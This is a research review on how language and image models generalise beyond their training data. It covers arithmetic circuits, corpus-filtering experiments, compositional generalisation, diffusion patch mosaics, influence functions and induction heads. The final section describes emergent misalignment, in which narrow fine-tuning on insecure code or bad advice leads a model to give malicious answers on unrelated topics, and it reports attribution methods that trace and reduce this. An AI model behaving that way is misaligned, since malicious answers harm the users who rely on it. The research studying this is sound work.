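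This evidence does not show the central step. To build the helix for a sum from the helices for the two numbers being added, a network needs something like the identity cos(a + b) = cos(a)·cos(b) − sin(a)·sin(b), which multiplies their sines and cosines. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find where or how GPT-J does this. They did find a helix for the sum at the end of the prompt, but any method that gets the sum right must leave some trace of it there. The evidence was also weaker for Llama3.1-8B, and they acknowledge that the clock may be one of several methods working together.

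### A bag of rules or one algorithm

The two accounts agree that a few heads move the numbers and about 1% of the neurons do most of the computation. They also describe many of the same neurons in different words. A neuron that fires for multiples of 5 follows a wave of period 5, and one that fires for numbers ending in 8 follows a wave of period 10 that peaks at 8. Ameisen and colleagues see their two routes as high-precision and low-precision versions of the clock.

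The researchers disagree about whether the neurons form a system. Nikankin and colleagues regard waves as only part of a larger and looser collection of rules, while Kantamneni and Tegmark claim that the important neurons either build a single helix for the sum or read from it. Some components do not fit the helix well. The subtraction neuron for multiples of 8 has a period that is not among the helix's four, and Ameisen and colleagues found features for sums that begin with a particular digit, which waves describe poorly. Kantamneni and Tegmark themselves found that the helix did worse than the statistical summary on whole-number division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation.

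The argument about features that fire for a sum of 5 also counts against the idea that a model does arithmetic with a bag of wholly independent rules. It applies to any neuron that fires when a weighted total is high enough, as neurons in GPT-J and Pythia do. In those models, a neuron can't respond cleanly to results from 150 to 180 using the two numbers separately, so some earlier component must have computed part of the result. Neurons in the Llama models multiply two totals together, so this constraint doesn't apply to them.

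Existing ablation results don't distinguish the heuristic account from the clock account. Removing the neurons for answers ending in 8 lowers accuracy on problems with those answers, as both accounts predict. The clock account predicts this because a neuron whose wave peaks at 8 contributes most to answers ending in 8.

The two studies also tested the models under different conditions. GPT-J got 80.5% of the additions right for Kantamneni and Tegmark, who used numbers below 100 and put instructions in the prompt, but only 23% for Nikankin and colleagues, who used numbers up to 300 and no instructions. The model may not use the same method in both cases. A fair comparison would apply both analyses to one model and one set of problems, and could then look at two things:

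- **The arrangement of the neurons.** In the addition network, neurons that share a frequency have evenly spread phases, which makes their errors cancel. If a language model uses a clock, its neurons for a given period should probably show a similar arrangement. Unrelated rules would have no reason to.
- **What the waves leave out.** Replacing each neuron's activity with its best-fitting waves removes everything irregular about it. If accuracy survives on a wide range of problems, the irregular part is unimportant. The quarter of performance that GPT-J lost in this kind of test could come from additional rules, or simply from imperfect fits.

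Which account is correct matters less to the question of matching than one might expect, because in both the model reaches its answer by adding many contributions that each fit many answers, and neither involves neurons that each store one problem. The accounts differ on whether a short formula describes how the contributions combine.

### Symbols, words and code

If a neuron responds to a sum only because it has learned a particular string of text, it should stop responding when the same sum appears in another form. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita tested this in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (July 2026), using three Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion weights. They wrote each problem as symbols, as a word problem and as Python code. Accuracy depended on the form, with the largest model getting 75% of multiplications right in symbols, 97% in code and 65% in words.

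For each form, Naganna and colleagues ranked the neurons in the later layers by their effect on the answer, then selected those that ranked highly in all three. For addition in the largest model, this gave 784 shared neurons. When they kept enough of the shared neurons and averaged out all the others in those layers, the model still supported the right answer to additions and subtractions almost as strongly as before. Removing the shared neurons did far more damage than removing the same number at random. They left the heads and the earlier layers intact throughout, so the result concerns only the last part of the computation.

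This is good evidence that the model does not recite memorised strings. A neuron that had stored the text "226 − 68 =" would be little help with a story about 226 apples. The evidence does not rule out such neurons, because the method keeps only neurons that matter in all three forms.

The neurons' roles are less stable than their identities. About a quarter of the 784 neurons fitted none of the heuristic types. Of the rest, only 54% received exactly the same set of types in all three forms, and the average over the four operations was 31%. Partial agreement was much higher, and well above chance. Exact agreement may be low because a neuron often follows several rules at once and the form of the problem changes which of them pass the 60% threshold. It might equally be low because the labels capture only part of what these neurons do.

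Naganna and colleagues also tried to repair mistakes on problems that the model got right in code or words but wrong in symbols. They copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of the multiplications, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that such failures come from the wrong activity in a shared circuit rather than from using a different circuit.

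That conclusion goes a little too far. The copied activations come from the layers where the model forms its answer, so in the successful run they already contain much of the right answer. Copying them would correct the output even if the failure began much earlier, for example when the model parsed the question incorrectly. The experiment does show that the later layers can use the same activations to produce an answer whatever form the question takes.

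All of these dissections concern models from 2024 or earlier that had to give their answer at once, as a single token. Much of the arithmetic that models do in 2026 meets neither condition. A model that writes out its working can split 226 − 68 into smaller steps and read its own intermediate results, so it need not compute the answer in one pass through its neurons. How a model divides numbers into tokens also matters. Gemma-2-9B, for example, reads numbers one digit at a time, so it must combine the digits in some way that the models studied here did not need. The heuristic neurons of Llama3-8B are a well-documented example of how a language model can do arithmetic, but current models may not do it the same way.

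## Experiments that withhold the relevant examples from training

Llama3-8B might have copied its right answer to 226 − 68 from its training text. Researchers who train a model themselves can rule this out by removing every example of a target, such as a grammatical construction, from the training data and then testing the model on that target.

Removing a whole kind of example from training is a stricter test than removing random pairs, because the remaining data resemble the target less closely. The held-out tests of the modular addition networks removed pairs at random, so when a pair such as 50 and 90 was held out, dozens of training pairs still contained 50 or 90.

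If the model does worse on the target than one trained on all the data, the difference shows how much the removed examples mattered as a group. Like any held-out test, this can rule out copying but reveals little about the model's components.

The filter can also miss examples. In *Under the Influence* (2026), the first filter for reflexive pronouns such as "herself" relied on the dictionary form of each word, and manual checks showed that it missed many cases. A filter for words like "ever", which normally need a negative or a question, relied on automatic analyses of sentence structure. These analyses were less accurate when related words were farther apart. In both cases the researchers switched to searching for the word forms themselves.

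### Grammar without the construction

Patil and colleagues (2024) used this design, known as filtered-corpus training, on fifteen grammatical phenomena. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up and reuses much of it. The training text is about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. The test uses pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" and the same sentence ending in "herself". A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

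Removing every sentence that contained a phenomenon from the training data generally had only a modest effect. The models must therefore have learned from indirect evidence, meaning sentences that don't contain the phenomenon but still help. The experiment does not identify those sentences, and Dai and colleagues later searched for them with influence functions.

This result calls for caution because some of the filters, including the one for passives, removed a construction only where it contained words from the test. A model could still learn the passive from other verbs, which is a much easier kind of generalisation. Twelve of the filters also depend on automatic sentence analysis, so they may have missed some examples.

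A small drop also means little if the model never learned the phenomenon. When Dai and colleagues trained models of the same design on the full data, the models scored only 55% on one phenomenon and 31% on another.

### "A beautiful five days"

Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied a single construction in more depth. English speakers normally say "five beautiful days", but they also accept "a beautiful five days", although "a" does not usually go with a plural. They found 2,448 examples of this construction in a corpus of 100 million words, about 0.02% of the utterances. They trained small transformers with and without these examples, replacing the removed examples with other text so that every model saw the same amount.

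The test used 2,027 phrases that people had rated as clearly acceptable and that did not occur in the training text. Each came with four faulty versions. For "a beautiful five days", they would be:

- "a five beautiful days"
- "beautiful five days"
- "a five days"
- "a beautiful days"

A model was right only if it scored the good version above all four. The score compares the probability the model gives a phrase with the probability expected from the frequencies of its words:

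score = (1/length) · log(probability from the model / probability from word frequencies)

This prevents a phrase from winning merely because its words are common.

Models trained on the construction were right about 70% of the time, and models that had never seen it were right 47% of the time. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, which treats the four comparisons as separate coin tosses. A model that ranked the five versions at random would put the good one first 20% of the time, so 20% is probably the fairer baseline. The 47% result is well above either figure, but the roughly 23-point drop shows that direct examples also helped considerably.

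A further comparison makes it unlikely that the models would have accepted just any odd word order. Misra and Mahowald replaced the 2,448 examples with scrambled ones, such as "five beautiful a days", and trained new models. These models got 43% of the tests right on the real construction, which they had never seen, and 37% on the scrambled one, which they had seen many times. This is presumably because the rest of English supports the real construction but not the scrambled one.

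Examples that the filter missed are unlikely to explain the result. The filter found 17 of the 18 examples in a final hand-checked sample. To test the effect of missing more, Misra and Mahowald added 300 phrases with scrambled word order to the training text. The models' scores on both the scrambled order and the real one hardly changed, so a few hundred missed examples would probably not have taught them the real construction either.

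Misra and Mahowald then also removed constructions that might be related to it, such as "a few days", which puts "a" before a plural, and "Six months is a long time", which treats a plural amount as a single thing. The unseen construction's score fell substantially, but it fell much less when they removed a larger amount of random text. Removing phrases like "the beautiful five days" made almost no difference, although they differ from the target by only one word.

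Simple word order also affected the score. In the corpus, an adjective follows "a" or "an" about 14.6 times as often as a number does. When Misra and Mahowald removed text until the two were equally common, the score fell. The same change strongly affected a simple model that predicts each word from the previous three, so grammar need not explain the drop. But that model got none of the test phrases right, so short word sequences alone do not explain the transformers' success.

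Misra and Mahowald also split the 2,448 examples into a half with more varied words and a half with more repetition. Models trained on the varied half gave new phrases higher scores, except when only the numbers varied.

### Constructions that do not transfer

Training a model on one construction does not always help it with related ones. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) describes an experiment by Howitt and colleagues (2024) on sentences in which a phrase appears away from its usual place. In "It was the book that she read", for example, "the book" is the object of "read" but comes before it. Linguists see the same relation in "The book, she read" and "What did she read?" Howitt and colleagues added extra examples of one such construction to the training data of LSTMs, an older type of language model, but the models did not improve on the others.

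Some phrases, which linguists call islands, also block this relation. One can't ask "What did she meet the man who wrote?", because the gap after "wrote" is inside an island. A corpus contains few sentences that break this rule and doesn't label them as wrong, so a model has to infer the rule from what is missing.

*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) reports mixed evidence on islands. Large pretrained models follow many island constraints but miss known exceptions, such as "Which papers did she file without reading?", where one question word fills two gaps. Models trained on 10 to 100 million words failed to learn two types of island under a stricter test. Misra and Mahowald trained their models on about as much text, so corpus size alone can't explain the different outcomes.

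Dai and colleagues also cite two studies from 2026, one by Lan and colleagues and one by Zhou and colleagues, in which models failed to generalise to some constructions. A success like the one with "a beautiful five days" therefore shows that such learning is possible, but not how common it is.

### A fact that no document states

A model can also learn a fact that no training document contains. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that had already learned a lot of geography, by training it further on a small specialised dataset. The documents gave distances and compass directions between real cities and five places with names like "City 50337". The hidden places were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos.

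A document that gives the distance from one city to Paris rules out most of the world, but it takes several such documents to identify Paris. A place 16,900 km from Sydney could be anywhere on a circle thousands of kilometres wide, centred on a point in the North Atlantic. A second distance gives another circle, which crosses the first at no more than two points, and a third is usually enough to choose between them.

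To guard against shortcuts, Treutlein and colleagues kept every real city in the training documents at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, so that the model could not identify it from a nearby city. They also added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them exactly to figures it had learned in its original training.

Researchers fine-tuned ten copies of a model, each on about 5,000 documents per place. For cities left out of the documents but similarly far away, the predicted distances were off by 283 km on average. The models were less accurate for cities closer than 2,000 km.

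Treutlein and colleagues then asked the models which city "City 50337" was, which country it was in, and what people commonly eat there. The documents contained no such questions. A model might answer "Paris" whichever hidden place the question was about, so the baseline measured how often it gave the same answer to questions about other places. The models consistently beat this baseline, both on multiple-choice questions and when they had to supply the answer themselves.

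The models may have inferred the city during fine-tuning, or they may have recalled several distances and combined them when asked. To test the second possibility, Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the documents in the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5 and did not let it write out any reasoning. The model essentially failed, and if it can't combine distances given in its prompt, it is unlikely to combine them from memory. However, the researchers did not try to optimise the prompts, so this evidence is only suggestive.

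Perhaps fine-tuning made the model's internal representation of "City 50337" similar to its representation of Paris, because the model could already estimate distances from Paris. The experiment can't confirm this, since it measured only the model's answers. Whatever the mechanism, the answer probably doesn't depend on a few identifiable documents, because thousands of others contain much the same information.

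Four other tasks gave similar results. In one, GPT-3.5 was trained on documents that contained only a function's inputs and outputs, such as 19 and 6, and it could sometimes state the rule, in this case dividing by 3 and rounding down. It failed to learn some functions altogether. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where the two were compared. Both models are old by 2026 standards, so their failures are weak evidence about what current models can infer.

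### New combinations of familiar parts

Training might also include all the parts of a problem but never the combination the model has to handle. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, tested whether ordinary networks learn to handle new combinations when they have more data and neurons.

They built artificial tasks from interchangeable modules. Each module is a grid of weights, and combining several modules means adding their grids, each multiplied by a chosen strength. The result defines a small network:

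y = Ω · ReLU((z₁Θ₁ + z₂Θ₂ + …)x)

Here x is the input, Θ₁ and Θ₂ are the grids, z₁ and z₂ are their strengths, and Ω is a final set of weights shared by all tasks. The network under test receives x and a description of the task, such as "use module A and module B", and must produce y.

The number of combinations grows very quickly. Choosing 6 modules out of 32 gives over 900,000 sets, even before their strengths vary, so no network of ordinary size could store them all. But Redhardt and colleagues proved that a network can approximate every combination with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a network.

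In practice, training often found one. Larger networks generalised better, and the number of training tasks they needed grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. With 16 modules and 3 per task, the networks' outputs accounted for 95% to 100% of the variation in the correct outputs for combinations they had never trained on. This held whether the task description was a sentence, a list of numbers or a set of worked examples.

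The training tasks had to meet two conditions:

1. **Every module must appear in training.** The network cannot learn what a missing module does. Modules that appeared only rarely also reduced accuracy, whereas a few unusually common ones did no harm.
2. **The combinations must connect all the modules.** If one group of modules only ever appears with its own members, the network can't learn how it combines with the rest.

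An example shows why the second condition is necessary. Suppose each module supplies two numbers. Solving a task means adding the chosen modules' numbers position by position, multiplying both totals by x, applying ReLU to each and adding the results. Modules A and B both supply (1, −1). Modules C and D either both supply (1, −1) or both supply (−1, 1), and the network must learn which from training tasks that combine only A with B and C with D.

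| Combination | If C and D supply (1, −1) | If C and D supply (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A with B, in training | 2 | 2 |
| C with D, in training | 2 | 2 |
| A with C, new | 2 | 0 |

These are the outputs for x = 1. The outputs in the first two rows also agree for every other x, so no amount of training on those two combinations can reveal the right answer to the third.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) found, in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, that image models learn to combine concepts when the training data contain a wider range of combinations, and that more data alone is not enough. Redhardt and colleagues scaled their data by adding new tasks, so more data meant more combinations. This may explain the apparent conflict between the two findings.

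Uselis and colleagues also found that wider coverage leads a model to represent a combination of concepts as the sum of a code for each concept. If the code for a red circle is a code for red plus a code for a circle, then the code for a red square equals red circle + blue square − blue circle. Such a model can represent a red square without having seen one. Two widely used pretrained image models, DINO and CLIP, did better than chance on new combinations but were far from perfect, which suggests they only partly have this structure.

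Redhardt and colleagues also found that when a network succeeded on new combinations of modules, they could identify which modules a task used from a weighted sum of the network's activations. When the network failed, this information was often missing from the deeper layers, even if it had been in the input. A direction in activation space that tracks module A responds to every task that includes A, so it matches a part that many training tasks share but does not store any one of those tasks. Being able to read this information from the activations does not prove that the network uses it.

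These results come from artificial tasks in which the researchers knew every module and controlled every combination. Nobody has a list of all the modules in ordinary text or photographs, so it is hard to tell in advance whether a training set drawn from them covers the combinations that will come up in use.

### Familiar patches in a new image

Image generators can produce the reverse case, in which every small part of an output matches something in training and only the whole is new. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) explains how this happens. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. It generates a new image by starting with pure noise and removing a little at a time.

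A perfect model of this kind could only reproduce its training images. At each step, it would move pixel p in the direction

Σᵢ wᵢ · (s·vᵢ(p) − v(p)) / (1 − s²)

where v(p) is the pixel's current value, vᵢ(p) is its value in training image i, and s rises from 0 to 1 as the noise disappears. The weight wᵢ is the probability that the noisy image came from training image i. Each training image therefore pulls the pixel towards its own value, and more similar images pull harder.

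Suppose there are two training images of one pixel each, black (−1) and white (+1). When s² is 0.5 and the pixel is at 0.2, white has a weight of 64%. If the pixel has moved to 0.4 by the time s² reaches 0.9, white has a weight of over 99.9%. A small early difference in weight thus grows until one training image has nearly all the weight. The same happens with larger images, because each training image has a single weight that applies to all its pixels.

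Real diffusion models often use convolutional networks, which compute the change to each pixel only from a patch around it. Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best such a network can do. The formula stays the same, but the weights now depend on how well the patch around pixel p matches each training image, so different parts of the picture can follow different training images.

Suppose the training set consists of an all-black and an all-white image, each with four pixels. If each patch is a single pixel, every pixel can become black or white independently. That allows 16 images, 14 of which are new. Larger patches overlap, so neighbouring ones have to fit together, but the number of possible mixtures is still enormous. Convolutional networks also treat all positions alike, apart from effects at the edges, so a patch in the new image can come from a different place in a training image. Kamb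 and Ganguli call an image assembled this way a patch mosaic.

The theory predicts individual images. When both started from the same noise, its output matched that of trained convolutional networks with a median r² (1 is a perfect match) of 0.94 to 0.96 on four sets of small images. These figures are for the type of network the theory predicted best on each set, after Kamb and Ganguli fitted the patch size at each stage. For networks that also contain attention layers, which connect distant parts of an image, the median fell to about 0.77 on small photographs. Patches therefore explain much of what those networks produce, but not how they make distant parts fit together.

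The patches are parts of the output, not components of the network. The theory compares the noisy image directly with the training set, while a trained network contains only weights. The theory's outputs and the network's can agree closely even if no neuron stores a patch.

An image made of good patches can also be wrong as a whole. Diffusion models are known for drawing people with too many or too few limbs, and Kamb and Ganguli trace such errors to patches that are too small late in the generation process. Each patch may show part of an arm correctly but be too small to show how many arms the person has.

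In *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025) use the same patch weights to estimate which training images contributed to a generated one, without access to the generator. They report results close to those of methods that use the model's gradients.

The table compares the main experiments.

| Study | Absent from training | Present in training | What the model got right |
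|---|---|---|---|
| Patil and colleagues | One grammatical phenomenon at a time, in some cases only with the test's words | The other Wikipedia sentences | Usually almost as much as before the removal |
| Misra and Mahowald | Phrases like "a beautiful five days" | Relatives such as "a few days" | 47% of test phrases, against 70% with the examples left in |
| Howitt and colleagues | Extra examples of the tested construction | Extra examples of a related construction | No more than before |
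| Treutlein and colleagues | Any statement of which city "City 50337" is | Its distances from faraway cities, and general knowledge of geography | The city, its country and its food, more often than the baseline |
| Redhardt and colleagues | Particular combinations of modules | Every module, in connected combinations | 95% to 100% of the variation in outputs, with 16 modules and 3 per task |
| Kamb and Ganguli | The generated image as a whole | Close matches for its patches | Local detail, but sometimes not the number of limbs |

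## Tracing outputs and components back to training data

Researchers can use influence functions to estimate how much each training example contributed to an output or a component of a trained model. If they withhold examples from training instead, they have to decide in advance which ones might matter. Retraining without each example in turn would be exact, but five million examples would require five million training runs.

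### The formula

Write θ for the model's weights, N for the number of training examples and L(z, θ) for the loss on example z. Write f(θ) for the quantity we want to explain, such as the log probability of an answer. Removing z from the training set would change f by approximately

(1/N) · ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The last factor, ∇L(z, θ), is the gradient of the loss on z. At the end of training, the gradients of all the examples cancel out, so without z the weights would move in the direction that increases the loss on z.

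How far the weights move depends on H, the Hessian, which describes how sharply the average loss curves as the weights change. Where many examples constrain a weight, the loss curves sharply and the weight hardly moves. The factor ∇f(θ) then converts the weights' movement into a change in f.

For example, suppose a model has two weights and 100 training examples. Ninety examples affect only the first weight and ten affect only the second. Each example has a target, and its loss is half the squared difference between the weight and the target, so each weight settles at the average of its targets. In each group, one example has a target 1 above the average. Both examples have a gradient of −1, but the curvature is 0.9 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second. The formula predicts that removing these examples lowers the first weight by 1/(100 × 0.9), or 0.011, and the second by 1/(100 × 0.1),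 or 0.1. The exact answers are 1/89, also about 0.011, and 1/9, or 0.111. Removing an example therefore changes a weight much more when few other examples affect that weight.

Unlike a path kernel, which adds up contributions over the whole of training, the formula needs only the final weights.

### Approximations and their cost

The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, so for a model with 7 billion weights it would have 49 billion billion entries. Researchers usually approximate it with a method called EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent and describes each one with much smaller grids of statistics.

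In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues applied EK-FAC to two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. Even without the attention layers, the approximation required about 70 billion numbers for the smaller model and 320 billion for the larger one.

The formula also needs a gradient for every training document. Ranking all the documents for a single question would take about as much computation as training the model. Ruis and colleagues therefore used a sample of 5 million documents, or 2.5 billion tokens, and compressed the gradients of all their questions so that they needed only one pass through the sample. In a small model, scores computed with their extra shortcuts correlated at 0.93 with scores computed without them.

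More computation would not fix every problem. The formula assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss, where it curves upwards in every direction. Neural networks rarely satisfy this assumption, and *Under the Influence* points out that the usual repairs change what the formula estimates. Dai and colleagues interpret their scores as a trained model's response to extra weight on a sentence, not as a prediction of the effect of retraining without it. Retraining also gives slightly different results each time, which can hide the effect of a single example.

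The scores can still identify training examples that matter. Ruis and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on 8,000 reading-comprehension questions, then scored each training example by its influence on the model's answers to 50 other questions. The model got 57% of those 50 questions right when retrained without 2,000 randomly chosen examples, and 38% when retrained without the 2,000 most influential ones. A simpler method that compares gradients and ignores the Hessian achieved most of this drop, lowering accuracy to 43%. Nobody has run this check on the pretraining of a model that size because it would cost too much.

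### Whether the scores find the right examples

*Under the Influence* describes a stricter test on small language models. The researchers trained one model on all the data and another without the examples of a target, such as a grammatical construction or a fact. They considered only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong. The withheld examples presumably made the difference on these items, so a good tracing method should rank those examples near the top.

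With the best of three approximations, sentences that contained the target made up 86% of the top ten for phrases like "there are few cars". The figure reached 51% for two other constructions and was 30% for reflexives such as "himself". A simple search for shared words scored 100% on reflexives, but it did worse than the best influence method on most other targets.

Most of the remaining top-ranked sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". A low score is therefore hard to interpret, because a top-ranked sentence that lacks the construction may be either an error in the method or indirect evidence.

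Facts were harder to trace. Sentences that named both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, made up at most 35% of the top ten. With one method on a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top-ranked sentences named only one half, and 22%, including some of the same sentences, had no verb, like "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers blame a scaling step that gives very short sentences too much weight.

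These figures come from ranking sentences by the difference between their influence on the right version of a test item and their influence on a wrong version. Ranking by influence on the right version alone did not work well for reflexives or for words like "ever" and "anymore", and most real uses of influence functions have no wrong version to compare with. The evaluation used one training run per setting and models no larger than GPT-2 medium, so it is a reason for caution about larger studies but does not measure their error.

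### Facts and worked answers

Ruis and colleagues asked each of their two models 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions were simple math problems, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line through two points, or solving 5x + 21 = 91 for x. The models wrote out their working, and the researchers traced the whole answer back to the training data.

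They then looked for the answer in the 500 top-ranked documents for each question, the top 0.01% of the sample. They found it for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. The larger model's questions were more obscure, such as when the Beinecke Library opened, so the lower figure doesn't show that the larger model depends less on documents containing the answer.

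For the reasoning questions, they found the answer only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one. They would have counted an answer as found even if its steps appeared in separate documents, such as 7 − 4 = 3 in one and 3 × 7 = 21 in another.

Ruis and colleagues searched part of the sample outside the top 500 and found solution steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, so a lack of answers in the sample does not fully explain the arithmetic result. For the slopes and equations, they found only three steps in total. The answers on those tasks may have been too rare in the sample to rank highly, whatever the models were doing.

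Many of the top-ranked documents showed how to solve the problem. Ruis and colleagues call this procedural knowledge. Documents containing the slope formula, or code for it, appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. One document contained a JavaScript function that computes (y2 − y1) / (x2 − x1).

A document that teaches a procedure should help with every question that uses it. Consistent with this, documents that were influential for one slope question also tended to be influential for the others. This pattern was absent among most of the factual questions and most of the control questions, which looked similar to the slope questions but needed no calculation. Some of the correlation among the slope questions came from how the steps were formatted.

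Formatting may be a bigger problem than that suggests. A worked answer consists largely of standard phrases, and a document can make those phrases more likely without making the right number more likely. Ruis and colleagues did not compare right and wrong answers to the same question, a comparison that *Under the Influence* found necessary for some targets. The wording of an answer can also be only loosely connected to its calculation. When finding the slope between (93, 28) and (74, 47), the smaller model computed 19/−19, wrote that it would multiply by −1, did not, and gave the correct slope of −1.

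Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might depend on rare documents that contain the answers, and that a sample of 2.5 billion tokens might have missed them. They consider this unlikely because the documents they did find were so relevant and sums with small numbers are so common. Their reasoning seems right for (7 − 4) × 7. But perhaps no document contains the slope between (93, 28) and (74, 47), in which case the model must have produced the answer from other material.

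It is less clear whether reasoning depends on more documents than factual recall does. Individual documents usually had less influence on reasoning, relative to the information in the answer. But in the larger model, the top-ranked documents accounted for slightly more of the total influence for reasoning questions than for factual ones. This could be noise, since the top document for the question with the most concentrated influence was irrelevant to it. Or a model may have to see a fact many times to remember it, which would spread the influence on factual answers over many documents.

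### Grammar from indirect evidence

Dai and colleagues used influence functions to search for the indirect evidence behind the results of filtered-corpus training. They trained five models, each with 67 million weights, on the full Wikipedia corpus, changing only the random starting weights.

They compared right and wrong versions from the start. Each test pair has a margin m, which is the log probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one. The quantity they traced was the average over many pairs of

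−log(1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ))

This gives more weight to pairs that the model gets wrong or gets right by only a small margin. A pair with a margin of 0 has a weight of 0.5, and a pair with a margin of 3 has a weight of 0.05.

For each phenomenon, the researchers ranked every training sentence and discarded those that a filter identified as direct evidence. They removed the top 60,000 of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, and trained a new model from the same starting weights. For comparison, they also trained models without 60,000 random sentences of matching length and similar word frequency. The test pairs differed from those used for the ranking.

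Removing the influential sentences reduced accuracy more for all fifteen phenomena and in all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The table gives accuracy for five of the phenomena, averaged over the five models.

| Test pair, with the wrong version after the slash | All data | Without random sentences | Without influential sentences |
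|---|---|---|---|
| This goose isn't / weren't bothering Edward | 93% | 93% | 90% |
| Craig explored that grocery store / stores | 94% | 94% | 86% |
| Only / Even Bill would ever complain | 82% | 84% | 42% |
| No man has revealed more than / at least 5 forks | 75% | 73% | 40% |
| It's herself who Karen criticized / criticized Karen | 55% | 51% | 6% |

The last figure, 6%, is surprising because guessing would give 50%, so the model strongly prefers the wrong version. Perhaps the rest of the corpus pushes it towards that version and the removed sentences had been counteracting this. Dai and colleagues caution that where a model has barely learned a phenomenon, removing sentences might only shift its preferences about the test's templates.

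The sentences were fairly specific to their phenomenon. Removing them lowered the score on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but on any other by only 0.3 points. Shared vocabulary doesn't explain the effect, since removing the 60,000 sentences whose words best matched the test pairs usually made little difference.

Shared structure explains more. One test sentence was "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves". An influential training sentence for the phenomenon it tests was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves". Both have a reflexive that refers back to a plural subject, but the training sentence lacks the relative clause that defines the phenomenon.

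Other sentences count as indirect only because the filter missed them. For pairs like "that grocery store", one of the influential sentences contains "those products", which is the same construction, but "products" wasn't on the filter's word list. Dai and colleagues did not count such sentences by hand, so part of the effect may come from what most people would call direct evidence.

Direct evidence, as the filters define it, made up at most 34.1% of the top 60,000 sentences for any phenomenon, partly because there was so little of it. The construction in the sentence about patients, for example, occurs in roughly one sentence in 10,000, so the corpus has only about 240 examples. But direct evidence made up most of the top 100 sentences for four phenomena, including 90% for sentences like "there aren't many lights darkening". This is also the construction that influence functions recovered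 best in *Under the Influence*. The models seem to learn some constructions largely from direct examples when they have them, even if they can also learn them without any.

### The origins of induction heads

All of this concerns outputs, which are easier to trace than components. None of the dissections of arithmetic circuits included an attempt to trace components to training data. The best evidence comes from induction heads, attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Marta Silva" has appeared once, an induction head raises the probability of "Silva" the next time "Marta" appears. It can do this for names that were never in the training data, so it does not store an example.

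Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, adapted the formula to a single attention head. They replaced f with a measure of how well the head performs its function, and computed the gradients and the Hessian using only that head's weights. They applied this method to four small Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million weights, during the part of training in which induction heads form.

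The most influential samples were highly repetitive, including XML and LaTeX markup, database rows, and gibberish such as "AczgAczgAczg". Copying an earlier pattern is a good way to predict the next token in such text, which probably explains why training on it strengthens these heads.

Chen and colleagues then repeated this part of training with changed data. Deleting the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the heads, while duplicating those samples made the heads form sooner. Deleting or duplicating the same number of random samples had little effect. The heads eventually reached similar strength whether the influential samples were deleted or duplicated, so those samples affected how fast the heads formed but not whether they formed.

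The top 10% of samples accounted for up to half the total influence, but no particular samples were necessary. Influential samples occurred evenly throughout the period, and those from one stage of training could replace those from another. When Chen and colleagues masked a random 95% of the samples, the heads still grew stronger.

They also had a language model describe the patterns in the 2,000 most influential samples and write programs that generate new text with the same patterns. Adding this synthetic text raised the induction scores of all four models by 10% to 16%. Patterns found with the largest model raised its own score by only 3%, less than patterns found with the smallest model did. These heads therefore seem to depend on repetition, which many different texts can supply, including new ones.

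The method measures only the direct effect of data on a head's own weights. Induction heads depend on earlier heads that track the previous token, and the scores do not count data that helped indirectly by shaping those earlier heads. Chen and colleagues also applied the method to models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, but did not retrain them to check the results.

Induction heads may be unusually easy to learn from any data, since almost all text contains repetition. A neuron that responds to subtractions whose result is divisible by 8 is useful much less often and might depend on far fewer training documents.

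### Tracing a direction in activation space

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) traced a different kind of component, a direction in activation space that tracks a trait such as "evil" or flattery. They argue that tracing a single output favours training texts with similar wording, whereas tracing a direction should find texts related to the trait.

They tested this on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples also behaves badly on unrelated topics. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained flaws such as insecure code, bad medical advice or mistakes in school mathematics. Removing the most influential examples and retraining made the models' answers less evil, as rated by another language model. Tracing the direction worked better than tracing individual outputs.

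Fine-tuning examples can affect a model's behaviour on very different subjects. For example, training on incorrect sums can lead to malicious answers about something else. But fine-tuning examples may be easier to trace than pretraining examples, because the dataset is small and changes the model quickly.

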